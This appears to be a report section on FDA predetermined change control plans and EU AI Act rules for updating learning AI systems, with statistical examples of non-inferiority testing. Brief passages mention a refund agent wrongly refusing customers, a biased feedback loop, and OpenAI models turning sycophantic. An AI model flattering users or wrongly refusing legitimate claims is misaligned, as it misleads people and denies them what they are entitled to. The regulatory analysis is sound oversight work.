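Three revisions clearly changed the character's behaviour in the intended direction. In seasons 2 and 4, the old version already behaved as the revision required, so those revisions had no measurable benefit. A test that required improvement over the old version would have rejected both.

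The revisions made little difference to the general quality of the responses. The full system scored 4.48 on a scale from 0 to 5 that covered faithfulness to the character and fit with the situation, while a version that kept the first season's beliefs, without later revisions or memories, scored 4.45. A version with only the current dialogue and no stored character scored 2.77, so most of the benefit came from having a detailed character.

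The same underlying model built the character, proposed the revisions, produced the reference decisions and rated the results, with no human raters. A bias in that model could therefore have affected every stage. A stronger test would use human raters and include seasons in which the character has one bad week but no lasting reason to change, to check whether the system leaves his beliefs unchanged.

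## Medical device rules: fixing the evidence before the software changes

When OpenAI's test scores were good but its testers had doubts, the company had no pre-agreed rule for deciding between them. In the United States, makers of AI-based medical software can settle such questions before they change anything by using a predetermined change control plan, which lists the changes a company intends to make to a device and the tests each change must pass. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, reviews the plan together with the device.

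A company generally needs a new FDA review for any change to a device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress removed this requirement for changes that follow an authorised plan. The U.S. Code requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product approved by promising to improve it later. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an older one. That comparison must use the older device as FDA first authorised it, before any changes under its plan, which limits gradual drift between products.

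FDA's current guidance for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The December 2024 version described the same three parts in detail. The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan is. A company that departs from its plan may be selling an "adulterated and misbranded" device, which FDA can seize. The statute covers all types of device, as FDA staff explained in a 2025 webinar, but FDA still lists its general device guidance as a draft.

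### The three parts of a plan

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. FDA recommends limiting the list to a few specific changes that the company can test. Typical changes are retraining a model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a group of patients who were rare in the original data. With few exceptions, the device must keep the same medical purpose and be used for the same kinds of patient.

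The modification protocol sets out how the company will make and test the changes. It covers four subjects:

| Subject | What the company should specify |
|---|---|
| Data | Where new cases come from, how experts establish the correct answer, and how test cases stay separate from training cases |
| Retraining | What triggers it and which parts of the software may change |
| Performance | The study design, measures, acceptance criteria and statistical tests |
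| Updates | How a new version reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the company monitors it |

Test cases should generally come from different hospitals than the training cases. This is a harder test than in most of the agent experiments, which drew both sets from one benchmark. FDA also asks companies that reuse test data how they will keep developers from learning too much about it. If a change misses its criteria, the company must record the failure and leave the change out. It can repeat the test only if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the plan.

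The company should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. Suppose a device detects 90% of emergencies, and each update is allowed to lose up to three points from the previous version. Five updates that each lose 2.5 points could all pass, leaving the device detecting only 77.5%. A comparison with the original would stop the second update. But comparing only with the original would let an update wipe out an earlier gain, as may have happened in Nakajima's experiments with Regimes.

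After release, FDA expects the company to monitor safety and performance. It asks applicants whether they have criteria for rolling back an update, and whether they will rerun old patient data on the new model and report any medically important differences. A shop that corrects its refund rule faces a similar question about whether to replay old cases, which may reveal customers the agent wrongly refused.

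In the impact assessment, the company weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone, then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. It writes the assessment before the changes exist, so the assessment is partly a forecast. The editing agent in Agentic Harness Engineering was poor at forecasting regressions. Engineers may do better, but tests of the finished device are stronger evidence. The protocol should therefore include tests of the whole device after each change and with the changes combined.

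### A patient monitor, inside and outside its plan

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices is intensive-care software that reads a patient's heart signal, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. Its maker plans to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) must stay within a set margin of the original's.

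FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is three points. The maker must show that any loss is smaller than the margin, which statisticians call a non-inferiority test. In practice, the whole confidence interval for the difference must lie above −3 points. Here are two invented results, with both versions tested on the same recordings:

| Emergencies tested | Detected only by the old version | Detected only by the new version | Difference in sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
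|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2 | 0 points | −3.9 to 3.9 | Fails |
| 1,000 | 25 | 20 | −0.5 points | −1.8 to 0.8 | Passes |

The change fails the smaller test even though the two versions did equally well, because 100 cases cannot rule out a loss of more than three points. A gate that rejects an edit only if the score falls, like the one Nakajima used, would have accepted it. Under a non-inferiority test, a company with too little evidence has to collect more before it can release the change.

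If the new version also reduces false alarms, the maker updates the label, informs users, documents the change and releases it without another FDA review.

In FDA's second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, but it can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add prediction to the device's approved uses, which requires a new submission because the plan included no method for testing predictions. The existing criteria cannot be used for this because they do not specify how far ahead a warning may come and still count as correct.

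FDA's other examples show where it draws the line:

| Device | Change | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin-lesion software | Runs on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum standard | No |
| Skin-lesion software | Uses images from a heat-sensing camera | Yes |
| Skin-lesion software | Gives its analysis directly to patients | Yes |
| Feeding-tube checker | Also detects collapsed lungs, with the same accuracy | Yes |
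| Ventilator software | Makes a planned change, but tests it against a different standard for the correct answer | Yes |

The ventilator change was in the plan and falls outside it only because the company changed how it judged the answers. The rule prevents a company from choosing an easier standard so that a disappointing result passes, but it also delays a company that has found a better standard.

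### Reasons, performance and causes

The FDA asks for a specific reason for changing each part of the software, but it does not ask the company to test that reason. The monitor's maker might say that the old model was trained on data from too few patients with irregular heartbeats. The new version passes if it meets its targets for false alarms and sensitivity, even if this explanation is wrong.

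Testing at other hospitals partly makes up for this. A model that has learned a quirk of one hospital's equipment will often do worse elsewhere, so the test can expose a bad shortcut that no one has identified. The cause affects the decision mainly when a change fails, because the company must show what went wrong before it can repeat the test.

### Automatic updates and local versions

A plan must state whether software will install updates automatically or a person will review them first. FDA will consider automatic updates but regards them as more complex, and suggests that companies set firm limits on how much such updates can change the device. FDA had little experience to draw on when it wrote this. Healthcare Dive reported at the time that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change during use.

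A plan can also allow different versions at different hospitals if it states which local conditions justify them. In the ventilator example, the maker retrains the model for patients with a particular disorder and installs the retrained version only at the hospitals where it applies. The labelling must describe the version each hospital has.

Local versions are harder to test because each one needs its own evidence. A hospital with 100 recorded emergencies would have too few to rule out a three-point loss in the monitor's sensitivity. Pooling cases from several hospitals would give more data, but it could hide a version that works badly at one of them. The shop would have the same problem if it let its agent learn separate refund rules for each branch.

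### Use so far

Most AI devices still have no plan for changes. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reviewed the 168 such devices authorised in 2024 and found that 28 (16.7%) had a plan, 15 of them in radiology. A plan gives a company permission to make the changes it describes, but the count does not show how many companies made those changes or whether patients benefited.

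The review also found gaps in what companies disclose about their evidence. FDA wants test data to represent the patients who will use a device, but only 26 of the 168 public summaries reported race or ethnicity, and 73 reported sex. A company may have given FDA more than it published, but outsiders often cannot check whether the original test was representative, let alone the test of a later update.

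*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (a disease that scars the lungs), was updated under a plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity and for specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test correctly clears. It also had to be non-inferior to the old version within subgroups of patients, and no patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The case shows that a company can apply criteria fixed years earlier to a new model, but one example is not enough to judge how well plans work in general.

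### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. These include many AI medical devices and systems used in areas such as hiring and credit scoring, but not an ordinary shop's refund agent. The provider of a high-risk system must have it assessed before putting it on the market, and again after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation.

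The documentation must describe the planned changes and the technical measures that will keep the system within the law. The Act does not require a separate protocol like FDA's, with acceptance criteria and statistical tests for each change. For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, providers carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body has to approve the list of changes. AI medical devices must also follow the EU's rules on changes to medical devices.

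Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Shao and colleagues studied a refund agent that developed this kind of feedback loop.

The Act, as adopted in 2024, applied these rules to uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A provider should confirm that the postponement has become law before relying on the later dates.

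Regulators are also trying to align national rules. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued guidance on these plans for software in 2026.

### The case for fixing criteria in advance

A company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find something that improved. A useless update with a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure has a 40% chance of appearing to help on at least one of ten independent measures. Naming the measure and threshold beforehand prevents the company from choosing them to fit the results. In Microsoft Foundry, by contrast, a developer decides whether to adopt a skill after seeing its results.

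Plans can also speed up improvements. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, warns that without such plans, repeated updates could create a bottleneck that keeps better software from patients. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that validating software once before sale is not enough if it changes in response to new data. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows how much time plans save.

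### Agents that learn things nobody listed

These benefits depend on someone being able to list the changes. That is feasible for a model that does one task and occasionally gets new training data. The shop could list a change to its refund deadline, but nobody would have thought to list a rule about cracked kettles. An agent might also write dozens of rules in a week. Requiring a new review for each rule would stop most of the learning, while approving whatever the agent learns would remove the protection.

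The shop could instead decide in advance which tests each kind of change must pass, without specifying the changes themselves. Any new refund rule might have to pass the same tests on past cases, while a rule that gave the agent a new power, such as issuing vouchers, would also need a person's approval. FDA's plans already work partly this way, since nobody knows a retrained model's weights in advance. But fixed tests can miss an effect that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's tests missed sycophancy.

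FDA has begun to consider the problem. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models (FDA, 2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). It contains 26 questions, some of them about AI agents.

According to the law firm Katten, the paper proposes basing requirements on a device's medical importance and degree of autonomy. It also suggests a "competency assessment", loosely modelled on the training of doctors, which would combine benchmark tests with confirmation in clinical use. This could suit a device with too many possible behaviours to list. But an agent, like a doctor, would keep learning after it passed, so a single assessment would not cover rules the agent wrote later.

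Device makers may also have to monitor the foundation model, the general-purpose model on which they build. Another company often supplies this model and can change it without altering anything the device maker's plan covers. Evidence gathered with the old model might not hold for its replacement, as with GRASP's skill libraries.

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. FDA has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). For now, a maker that wants its device to keep learning after sale without repeated reviews must describe the changes in advance.
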